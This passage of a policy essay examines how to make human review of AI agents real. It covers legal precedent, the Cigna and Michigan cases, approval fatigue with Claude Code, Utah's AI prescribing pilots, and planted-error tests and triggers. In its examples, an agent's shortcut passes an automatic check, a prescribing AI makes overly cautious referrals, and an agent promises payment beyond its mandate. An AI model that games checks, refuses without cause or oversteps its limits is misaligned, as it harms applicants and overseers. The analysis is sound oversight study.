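A fault that affects every payment is easy to find, so the timing of the checks matters more than their number. An officer has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault in the first payment checked, and only about a 1 per cent chance of missing it in five checks. If officers sampled one payment in twenty, the agent would make 100 payments by the time five had been selected, and the office would lose $30,000. If they left the week's sample until Friday afternoon, they might not find the fault until the office had lost nearly the whole $480,000.

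The mandate's spending limit gives only a little protection. The agent makes 320 small payments a day, averaging $1,000 each. If the fault added $300 to each payment, the agent would reach its $400,000 daily limit after about 307 payments, with about $92,000 already lost. If the fault added only $200, the day's total would be $384,000 and the limit would not stop the agent.

A better arrangement is to hold each day's small payments until the afternoon and check 16 of them before releasing the rest. The office would still do 80 reviews a week for $800, but it could stop a fault before any money left the city's account. An officer who found a mistake would block the whole batch while someone investigated. Families would wait up to a day longer for their money, though the office could exempt emergencies.

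This changes the original answer for small payments from auditing them afterwards to checking a sample beforehand, but it does not justify reviewing all of them. The reasoning also depends on each check being an independent chance to notice the fault. If all the officers shared the agent's misunderstanding of a rule, 16 checks would be little better than one. Occasionally sending an inspector to see the repair would provide a different kind of evidence.

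A fault that affects only some payments is harder to catch. If it affected one payment in twenty, 16 checks would have only about a 40 per cent chance of revealing it on the first day, and a week of checks about 90 per cent. But such faults are most likely to appear when something changes, which the office usually knows about. On the first day after a model update, officers could check 99 payments before releasing the batch. This would cost $990 and give them at least a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault.

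## Making sure that human review is real

The invented housing office's review plan assumes that officers consider each decision they approve and that they notice 60 per cent of the agent's mistakes. American judges have required officials to consider the evidence since 1936, but since 1941 they have largely stopped asking whether officials do so. Evidence from benefit fraud, health insurance and software development suggests that an office deploying an AI agent should check both assumptions.

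### The Morgan cases

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and knew only what his staff had told him. Another official had heard their arguments but took no responsibility for the result. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" the statute required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could take, sift and analyse testimony, but the person making the decision had to "consider and appraise" the evidence. On this reasoning, an AI agent could summarise a claim file, but the officer would still have to weigh the evidence in it.

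The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time, read the agencies' briefs at home, and discussed the case with the officials who drafted the 180 findings. The record ran to about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and said that courts should not probe his mental processes. It struck down the order anyway, because the officials who drafted the findings had also argued the case against the agencies, and the agencies never had a chance to see the findings and answer them.

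The dispute came back twice more. In the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record, just as nobody may question a judge. Courts assume both to be "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". Lawyers call this a presumption of regularity, and courts make exceptions to it mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

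The presumption is reasonable for a Secretary who sets one schedule of fees after three years of proceedings. It is much weaker for an officer who approves a machine's recommendations all week, because even a conscientious officer will miss mistakes if the queue leaves no time to open the files. Courts also used to be able to treat careful written findings as a sign that somebody had thought about the case, but an AI agent can write such findings for every refusal, whether or not anyone reads them.

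The claims system can log which documents the officer opened and for how long. Courts could therefore keep the ban on questioning officials about their reasoning, but require the office to show from its records that a review took place. If every refused applicant could demand those logs, the office might spend more time in court than on claims. Having a regulator periodically inspect the whole office's logs instead would avoid most of that litigation.

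The 1938 ruling suggests another protection. Before an officer decides, the office could send the family the agent's proposed refusal and the reasons for it. The family might reply with facts that the officer could not have found in the file, however carefully they read it.

### Reviews by federal agencies

Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American law already requires "substantive human involvement" when agencies use AI to write regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies that rely on mathematical models must explain their assumptions and methods, so an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results. Officials must also deliberate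 on the proposal and consider significant public comments.

The main example is a plan by the US DOGE Service, a Trump administration body, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. For comparison, the hypothetical housing office allows 15 minutes to review a single repair grant refusal.

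Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They do not say how much involvement is enough, and they accept that agencies may do far more than rubber-stamp a model's output. Their standard would also be hard to enforce because, under the 1941 ruling, courts cannot ask officials how they studied a proposal. The public knows about the 12 minutes because the Washington Post obtained the plan. If nobody had leaked it, a court might never have found out. Agencies with a duty of substantive involvement therefore also need a duty to keep records of it.

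### Michigan's fraud findings

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) offers a rare comparison between findings that a computer made alone and findings that staff also handled. The agency re-examined 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had penalised someone for benefit fraud and the person had not appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review of more than 20,000 computer-only cases had found an error rate of 93 per cent.

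In most of the reversed cases, the computer had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly attributed it to intentional fraud.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so these figures do not show that human involvement halved the error rate. They also leave out anyone whom an investigator cleared, because the agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty. Suppose that 85 of every 100 people referred to investigators were innocent of fraud, as in the computer-only group. If the investigators cleared 73 of those 85 and nobody else, 12 of the remaining 27 penalties would be wrong, which is 44 per cent, and the investigators would have caught 86 per cent of the mistakes. But if the computer referred stronger cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong to begin with, the investigators might have caught none. An office that wants to know what share of mistakes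 its reviewers catch has to keep records of the decisions they overturn as well as those they approve.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that investigators also contacted the claimants in these cases. Any improvement may have come from those conversations rather than from reviewing cases on a screen. Even so, almost 10,000 wrong findings got through a process that included staff.

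### Cigna's denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied claims without opening patients' files, according to internal records that the news organisation ProPublica examined in 2023. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and a doctor signed the denial when the two did not match. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected cases without examining them, and that it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster.

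Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases, and expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. When one patient appealed, an outside reviewer found his $350 blood test justified seven months after he had it. The company would learn little about its mistakes from so few appeals.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case continue. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that an algorithm's decision did not meet this requirement just because a medical director "pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The ruling shows what the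 law forbids but does not establish what Cigna did, because a judge must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage of a lawsuit.

The judge was willing to consider how long a review took, which the Supreme Court had refused to do in the Secretary of Agriculture's case. But the 1941 presumption protects public officials, and Cigna is a private company that had made a specific promise. A city could put itself in Cigna's position by promising applicants, in its published rules, that an officer will read the file before refusing a claim.

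Three of the patients could not pursue their complaints about the algorithm because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that claimants in other lawsuits have struggled with the same problem. The housing office could prevent this problem by stating in each refusal letter whether an AI agent recommended the decision and which officer reviewed it.

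### Approving a coding agent's requests

The most direct evidence about people supervising AI agents comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were approving 93 per cent of requests when Anthropic introduced an automated alternative, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026.

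Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Planting a dangerous command among the requests is a more informative test. The software company Hyrax reports that people testing Claude Code caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline.

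Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. The difference fits the idea that people exercise judgement when reviewing a whole piece of work but stop doing so after dozens of small requests. Another possible explanation is that plans contain more to disagree with than single commands do.

The 13.6 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the housing office's catch rate, because Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent interrupts people less, and because programmers approving commands do a different job from officers reading claim files. It is still a good reason to measure the office's rate before relying on 60 per cent.

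### Whether to abandon review or improve it

In 2022, before AI agents were in wide use, the policy scholar Ben Green argued that people could not do what human oversight policies asked of them. He had surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He also argued that requiring oversight could make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting the blame to whoever signed off. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to put that evidence to public review. The Claude Code results support this demand, but they give less support to a general pessimism about people, since the rejection of plans suggests that the form of the review matters.

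Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, make a similar criticism of how companies supervise AI agents. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret what the agent is doing, including its intermediate steps.
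- Control: the person can limit the agent's tools, data and actions.
- Intervention: the person can stop or correct the agent in time.

Companies tend to concentrate on giving reviewers ways to intervene, because adding an approval prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. But the ability to pause an agent is of little use if reviewers don't understand its actions well enough to know when to pause it.

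Passi and Singh also distinguish three practices by timing. Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts, monitoring means watching it work, and auditing means checking afterwards. All three are hard. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

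Their own fieldwork, in a computational biology laboratory, shows why checking the answer is not enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team found the mistake only by examining the agent's method. The housing agent could similarly refuse an ineligible claim because the letter was badly written. An officer who checked only whether the decision was correct would approve the refusal, and the agent might later refuse an eligible family for the same reason.

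Bad reviews are a reason to design better ones, and the laboratory also provides evidence for this. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, a researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and a glance at the plot can reveal an error. Some errors still leave the plot looking plausible, such as one that shifts every label by one video frame, but the reviewer can quickly check the agent's work against how real flies walk. The housing office could similarly show officers the inspector's photograph beside the agent's description of the leak.

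Passi and Singh would accept much of this reply. They recommend better tools, and want organisations to give reviewers time, training, expertise and authority. They object to treating a lone user as the safety mechanism. But they go too far if their statement that human oversight "will always be necessary" means that someone must review every action. Agents will keep making some mistakes, but reviewing every small payment would cost more than it saved. They do show that somebody must set the agent's limits, audit its work and answer for the results.

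Better screens also cannot make every kind of review work. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she approved each reply, but she might notice harm too late if she looked only at overall patterns. They argue that she should set rules, values and conditions for referral in advance, inspect the results and then revise the rules. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental. It fits the housing office's letter-drafting agent better than its refusals, because each refusal is a separate decision with its own file, which an officer can examine before it takes effect.

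### The lowest useful catch rate

Refusals and recoveries lose $80 on average if nobody reviews them, so under the review formula a $10 review pays for itself when the catch rate is at least 12.5 per cent. Payments above $2,000 lose $60 on average, so the catch rate must be at least about 16.7 per cent. The table applies the rates from the Claude Code test to these decisions purely as an illustration.

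| Catch rate | Gain or loss per review of a refusal or recovery | Gain or loss per review of a larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the office's assumption) | +$38.00 | +$26.00 |
| 17% (early in a session) | +$3.60 | +$0.20 |
| 13.6% (average) | +$0.88 | −$1.84 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | −$6.00 | −$7.00 |

At a catch rate of 5 per cent, the office would lose money on every review, even though an officer had signed every decision. The minimum catch rate also rises if officers overturn correct decisions. If they overturned one correct refusal in 200, at a cost of $2,000 each time, the minimum for refusals would almost double, to 24.5 per cent.

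A law that requires only that a human reviewer be present would treat all four rows of the table as equally good. The legal duty should therefore also cover the quality of the review. If a legally required review falls below the minimum, the office has to improve it.

### Tests a regulator can apply

Planting errors is the best way to measure a catch rate, because the tester knows the right answer. The housing office could take old claims it has fully studied, attach wrong refusals to them, and add five a week to the officers' queue. Officers should know the office runs such tests, but not which files are planted, and the claims system must keep the planted refusals from being sent out. After 13 weeks the office would have 65 results. If officers had caught 39 of the errors, their catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points, which is far above the minimum. The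 extra reviews would cost $650.

People can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. Officials who believed in income averaging would never have planted a Robodebt demand as an error. So the office should also pick some approved files at random and have an outsider, such as the city auditor, review them from the beginning. The auditor should choose the planted errors as well, because a manager who wanted a good score could make them obvious.

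Override rates are easier to collect but can mislead. If 4 per cent of refusals and recoveries are wrong and officers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, they will overturn about seven of the 300 each week and approve 97.6 per cent. Even perfect reviewers would approve 96 per cent, so an approval rate like Claude Code's would not be alarming in this office. But over 13 weeks officers should overturn about 94 decisions, so zero overrides would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the files. A regulator should compare the override rate with an independent estimate of the error rate. It should not set a minimum number of overrides, because officers could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

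Nobody can read a claim file in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time per case can expose a sham review. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was good, because an officer can leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. The regulator should therefore look at which documents the officer opened as well as the time.

Caseload is the only test that a regulator can apply before the agent starts work. At 15 minutes each, the housing office's 480 weekly reviews would fill its three officers' working hours, leaving no time for holidays, training or difficult files. If one officer fell ill, the other two would have ten minutes for each review. The office should either hire a fourth officer or decide in advance which work will wait. It should also break up long runs of reviews, because performance fell sharply during the Claude Code sessions.

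Finally, officers must be able to object without being penalized. A regulator can ask whether managers reward speed, as Cigna's scorecards might have, and what happened to the officers who objected most often. Tired officers will also approve if the screen lets them do so with one click but requires a page of reasons to object. The office could require two sentences of reasons for either choice, naming the fact in the file that the officer found most important.

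### AI reviewers

If a classifier blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people block 13.6 per cent, an office may reasonably ask why it should use people. In Anthropic's figures from real use, serious unintended harm was also less common under automated review (2.4 per cent of sessions) than when users approved requests themselves (6.3 per cent). Users may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewer.

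An AI reviewer could make it worthwhile for the housing office to check small payments, which are not worth an officer's time to review individually. If it caught 89 per cent of incorrect payments, it would prevent up to $2.67 of loss per payment, or about $4,270 a week, and might cost a few cents per payment. If it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the correct payments, officers would check about 79 files needlessly, at a cost of $790. The reviewer would still be worth having, but only if it performed as well on repair grants as the classifier did on computer commands, which the office would have to test.

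An AI reviewer is also a delegate, so it needs a mandate, a named person accountable for it, and a new test whenever its supplier changes the model. It may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same company, and an applicant's letter that misleads the agent could mislead the reviewer too. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on an agent's explanation of why it acted.

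An AI reviewer also does not satisfy a law that requires a human decision. The office can use one to block a payment or to send an officer the refusals that most need attention, but it should not let the AI approve a refusal in the officer's place. Officers may also check a file less carefully if they know an AI has already reviewed it, so the office should measure their catch rate again after introducing an AI reviewer.

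A third system added to check the second would itself need checking. A human auditor can instead supervise the AI reviewer without repeating its work, by planting errors among the payments and studying a random sample of those it let through. Because the reviewer does not get tired or resent being tested, the auditor could plant hundreds of errors in an afternoon, and would soon know how often it catches familiar mistakes more precisely than they could know this about any human officer.

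## Widening and withdrawing authority as the record grows

An organisation seldom knows in advance how well an AI agent will do a job, so it can start with close control and relax it as evidence comes in. The US state of Utah is taking this approach with AI systems that prescribe medicine. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived those requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

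### Utah's prescribing pilots

The earlier pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI checks the patient's identity and old prescription label, and asks about side effects and other medicines. It then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

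Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that it covers only topical acne treatments. Both pilots loosen physician review in three stages. Bruce (2026) describes Nolla's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

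| Physician review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Nolla's thresholds are lower than Doctronic's even though its AI is allowed to start a treatment. That may be justified because its mistakes are likely to do less harm. A badly chosen acne cream will usually just irritate the skin, while Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding.

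Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from Doctronic's first five months, based on a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disagreements, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. This method favours the AI, because a second review only of disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and reviewers thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overly cautious.

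State officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This is encouraging, but an agreement rate counts two doctors' disagreement over ordering a blood test the same as an AI's failure to catch a drug interaction. Doctronic therefore also rated the risk in each disagreement and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

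In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live, and they argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to defend physician oversight. Other doctors are less worried, including N. Lance Downing of Stanford, whom Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) interviewed.

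Doctronic replies in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The disagreement resembles the old debate about which tasks are ministerial and which need discretion. Both sides could be right, since a refill may need more judgement than busy doctors give it.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and said they could modify or cancel it if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. This answers the board's concern about the first stage but not about the last, when physicians will review at most one renewal in ten.

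The benchmarks are also vague. Doctronic's agreement names what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Officials have been cautious so far, and Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months. But an office that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one the agent has already met. Utah will need clear standards even more as the programme grows, because officials have asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

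### What an error-free record proves

Even a perfect record in the first stage would leave considerable doubt about the AI's error rate. If an AI makes mistakes at random in a share *p* of cases, the probability that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An AI that was wrong 3 per cent of the time would therefore get through the 100 cases of Nolla's first threshold without a mistake about one time in 20 (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05).

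Statisticians often treat 5 per cent as the point below which an explanation becomes implausible. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

***p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3 ÷ *n***

The true rate could be far lower than this limit. It could also be higher if reviewers miss mistakes, because an "error-free" record means only that nobody noticed any. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice 60 per cent of mistakes, as in the invented housing office.

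| Cases with no mistake found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers notice every mistake | If they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.4% |

These limits depend on how many cases physicians review, not how many the AI handles. Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 patients in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10 per cent. Physicians would then review 350 cases in total instead of 1,250, and an error-free record would rule out only error rates above about 0.85 per cent.

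Rare but dangerous mistakes are even harder to rule out. If the AI made one in every 1,000 patients, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for Doctronic's long list of drugs. If 1,250 patients each renewed one drug and the renewals were spread evenly over the list, each drug would have only six or seven cases. Seven correct renewals of a drug are compatible with an error rate of up to 35 per cent for that drug. Patients may also change their behaviour once they learn which answers lead to a renewal. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's AI found potential vulnerabilities, although the state thinks the safeguards protect typical users.

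Utah's thresholds would be of little use to the housing office because its agent handles 400 claims a day and would pass its 500th on the second morning. The office could instead derive a threshold from the cost of its reviews. Reviewing a payment above $2,000 costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $3,000, so reviewing stops paying for itself when officers catch fewer than one mistake per 300 reviews. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, the office would need about 900 consecutive reviews with no mistakes found, which would take nine weeks.

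At the agent's current error rate of 2 per cent, officers would catch about 11 mistakes in 900 payments, so the agent would be very unlikely to pass by luck. It could still pass if officers stopped reading the files, so the office should plant errors during the same nine weeks. The office should also wait until the record covers a winter, because summer claims are little evidence of how the agent handles storm damage.

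### Trusting a trainee with one task at a time

Hospitals have to make similar decisions about trainee doctors. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should trust a trainee with one task at a time, such as admitting a patient or prescribing a drug. He called these tasks "entrustable professional activities". For each one, the supervisor places the trainee on a five-level scale:

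1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task alone, and a supervisor comes quickly if called.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

Utah officials are considering something similar, and list a state-monitored "digital residency" among possible ways to license medical AI.

Granting authority separately for each task suits AI agents. The housing office could stop reviewing every larger payment but still require its approval for every refusal, because the agent's record on payments doesn't show how well it handles refusals.

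It is riskier to infer from an agent's performance on one task that it is ready for another. A trainee who treats asthma patients well has usually shown that she is careful and knows her limits, which will also help her treat pneumonia. An AI agent's abilities may vary more from task to task. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases. In the renewals pilot, the first reviewer agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. The two studies measured different things, so the gap does not prove that the skill failed to transfer. But an official who had relied on the earlier figure would have expected the reviewer to disagree with about one recommendation in 125, and the reviewer disagreed with about one in 11.

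The third level is a poor fit for AI agents because it depends on a trainee calling for help at the right time, which agents do unreliably. The fifth level needs separate evidence because deciding claims well does not show that an agent can find another agent's mistakes.

AI agents have one advantage over trainees. An office can test an agent on thousands of old claims before it affects any applicant, and every copy of that version will have the same record, whereas a hospital has to build a new record for each new doctor.

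### When corrections hide a worsening agent

An office can also be misled by measuring the wrong output. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the term "masking" for what happens when reviewers fix an agent's mistakes and managers then judge the agent by the corrected results. If the agent's own success rate is *s* and reviewers catch a share *c* of its mistakes, the success rate after correction is

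***s* + (1 − *s*) × *c***

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 66.7 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its mistakes. After their corrections, the success rate is 90 per cent, which makes the agent look 35 per cent better than it is. If the agent's own success rate fell to 50 per cent, the corrected rate would fall only to 85 per cent.

The paper is mainly theoretical, with simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, but simple arithmetic shows its basic point. Of the housing agent's 300 weekly refusals and recoveries, 12 are wrong. Officers catch about seven, so about five reach families. Suppose that over a year the agent's mistakes doubled to 24 a week, while better training raised the officers' catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent. About five wrong decisions a week would still reach families, and a manager who looked only at the letters sent out would see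 no change. If she concluded the agent no longer needed review and ended it, all 24 would reach families.

Azevedo's remedy is to base the agent's authority on its output before officers correct it. The housing office should therefore save each recommendation before an officer opens the file, count how many the officers correct, and use the share of planted errors they catch to estimate how many recommendations were wrong in total.

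Utah's published agreement rates pass this test because they compare the AI's own recommendations with physicians' judgements. Utah's statement that nobody had reported a serious safety incident is much weaker evidence for giving the AI more authority. A physician had approved every prescription, so the lack of incidents shows only that the AI and the physicians were safe together.

### Why agencies rarely take power back

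Widening an agent's authority is safer if the office can reverse the decision, but the history of delegation among humans is discouraging. In *Submerged Independent Agencies*, Feinstein and Nou examined powers that political appointees in American agencies formally delegated to civil servants between 1979 and 2019. They found 1,596 grants and only 48 revocations, about one for every 33 grants.

The law does little to stop agencies from revoking a delegated power, since they can usually do so without consulting the public. Feinstein and Nou point to practical obstacles. Someone has to draft a notice, get several offices to agree to it and, on a commission, win a vote. In 2011 the FCC voted three to two to let one of its bureaus settle disputes about mobile data roaming. When the bureau later sided with T-Mobile, Republican commissioners objected, but they did not have the votes to take the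 power back.

Outsiders too may object when delegated authority is withdrawn. In 2020 the US health secretary took back the Food and Drug Administration's power to sign its own rules. Interest groups and a congressional subcommittee protested, and his successor returned the power the next year.

Superiors may not know what they have delegated. Staff at the SEC, the financial regulator, could act alone under more than 376 rules, and a former commissioner warned new ones that they might first read about a "Commission action" in a newspaper.

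Most of the civil servants may have used their powers well, so a low rate of revocation does not prove that anything has gone wrong. The count also treats trivial and important powers equally, and one official made 121 of the grants on a single day. But the obstacles to revocation do not depend on how well the delegate performs, so they would protect a bad delegate as much as a good one.

An office with an AI agent will face most of the same obstacles. Managers forget which permissions they have granted, the supplier defends its contract, and other departments come to depend on fast decisions. Good intentions are unlikely to overcome these obstacles, so the office should decide in advance when the agent will lose authority.

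### Expiry dates, triggers and updates

Feinstein and Nou suggest regular expiry dates, so that authority ends unless someone renews it. Both Utah agreements last 12 months, and the housing agent's mandate lasts 13 weeks. Renewal could become a formality, so the head of grants should have to see a new estimate of the agent's uncorrected error rate before signing.

Azevedo's model applies a similar idea to evidence by giving old results less weight. In one example, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time gets credit for only 66.7 per cent, because some of its record is out of date and the model counts outdated evidence as no evidence. An agent that nobody has tested recently would gradually lose its claim to authority, even if its early results were excellent.

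A trigger can withdraw an agent's authority sooner than an expiry date would. Suppose the agent has gone nine weeks without a mistake, so officers now check only 20 of the 100 larger payments each week before releasing them. The office could programme the payment system to require approval of every larger payment again as soon as officers find one mistake.

The trigger would cause some false alarms. If the agent's true error rate were an acceptable 0.3 per cent, the trigger would have about a 13 per cent chance of firing in any four weeks. If the rate had risen to 4 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. A sensitive trigger makes sense because full review adds 80 reviews a week at a cost of $800, and with a 4 per cent error rate, those reviews would prevent about $5,760 of loss.

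The system should withdraw an agent's authority automatically, because a manager with a backlog will be tempted to treat the first mistake as a fluke. People should decide only whether to restore that authority, after they have found the cause of the mistake.

The supplier should have no veto over such a change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including the company, to sign any amendment to Nolla's safety protocol. Doctronic's agreement gives the state more control because the Office's director can amend the protocol in writing.

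An updated model may behave so differently that it is in effect a new delegate with no record. After results showed that Doctronic's AI was making overly cautious referrals, one of the company's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might help patients, but the existing agreement rates were measured on the more cautious version. The newly approved cases would be the ones the AI had previously found doubtful, and its record on easier cases would be little evidence of how well it handles them.

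Putting the housing agent back under full review after every model update would be the safest policy, but each review period would last at least nine weeks. If the supplier updated the model every quarter, the agent would hardly ever use the authority it had earned.

A cheaper approach is to run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past claims and study only the claims where they disagree. If they disagreed on 3 per cent, two officers could study the 60 files in a week, at 80 minutes per file and a total cost of $3,200. The office could then let the new version recommend decisions on live claims for a few weeks while the old one continued to make them. Comparing the versions would miss any mistakes that both made, and it requires a contract that keeps the old version available. If the new version did worse on one type of claim, the office could withhold authority for that type alone.

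### Keeping people who can do the work

All of these designs depend on somebody being able to take over when the agent loses its authority. The housing office needs only four officers for its reviews, and they could decide 120 of the 2,000 weekly claims. Deciding all of them would take 67 officers.

At $40 an hour, three more officers would cost about $250,000 a year, compared with about $5.6 million for 67. The office would then have seven officers, who could decide 210 claims a week, or roughly one in ten. They would cover the most urgent leaks, though not replace the agent, while the office tested a replacement or went back to an earlier version.

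The extra officers would also need practice, since someone who only approves recommendations may forget how to decide a claim without one. The office could have them decide 90 claims a week without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their answers with the agent's. Each disagreement would go to a colleague who did not know which answer was the agent's. The reserve would then also measure the quality of the agent's uncorrected work, without the agent's recommendations influencing the officers' decisions.

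Utah could have more trouble taking the work back. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. That shortage is a good reason to try AI renewals, but it would make the pilot hard to end once thousands of patients relied on it. Before the last stage begins, the state could require Doctronic to keep enough physicians under contract to handle renewals for several months after a shutdown. This would reduce the savings from automation but make the state's power to cancel the pilot more credible.

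## When an agent exceeds its authority: ratifying, undoing and answering for the act

Withdrawing an AI agent's authority does not undo the actions it has already taken. Suppose the agent in the invented housing office writes to a family promising $12,000 for a new roof, although its mandate limits each claim to $10,000. The payment system blocks the transfer, but by then the family has hired a builder. The office has to decide whether to honour the promise, and a court may require it to.

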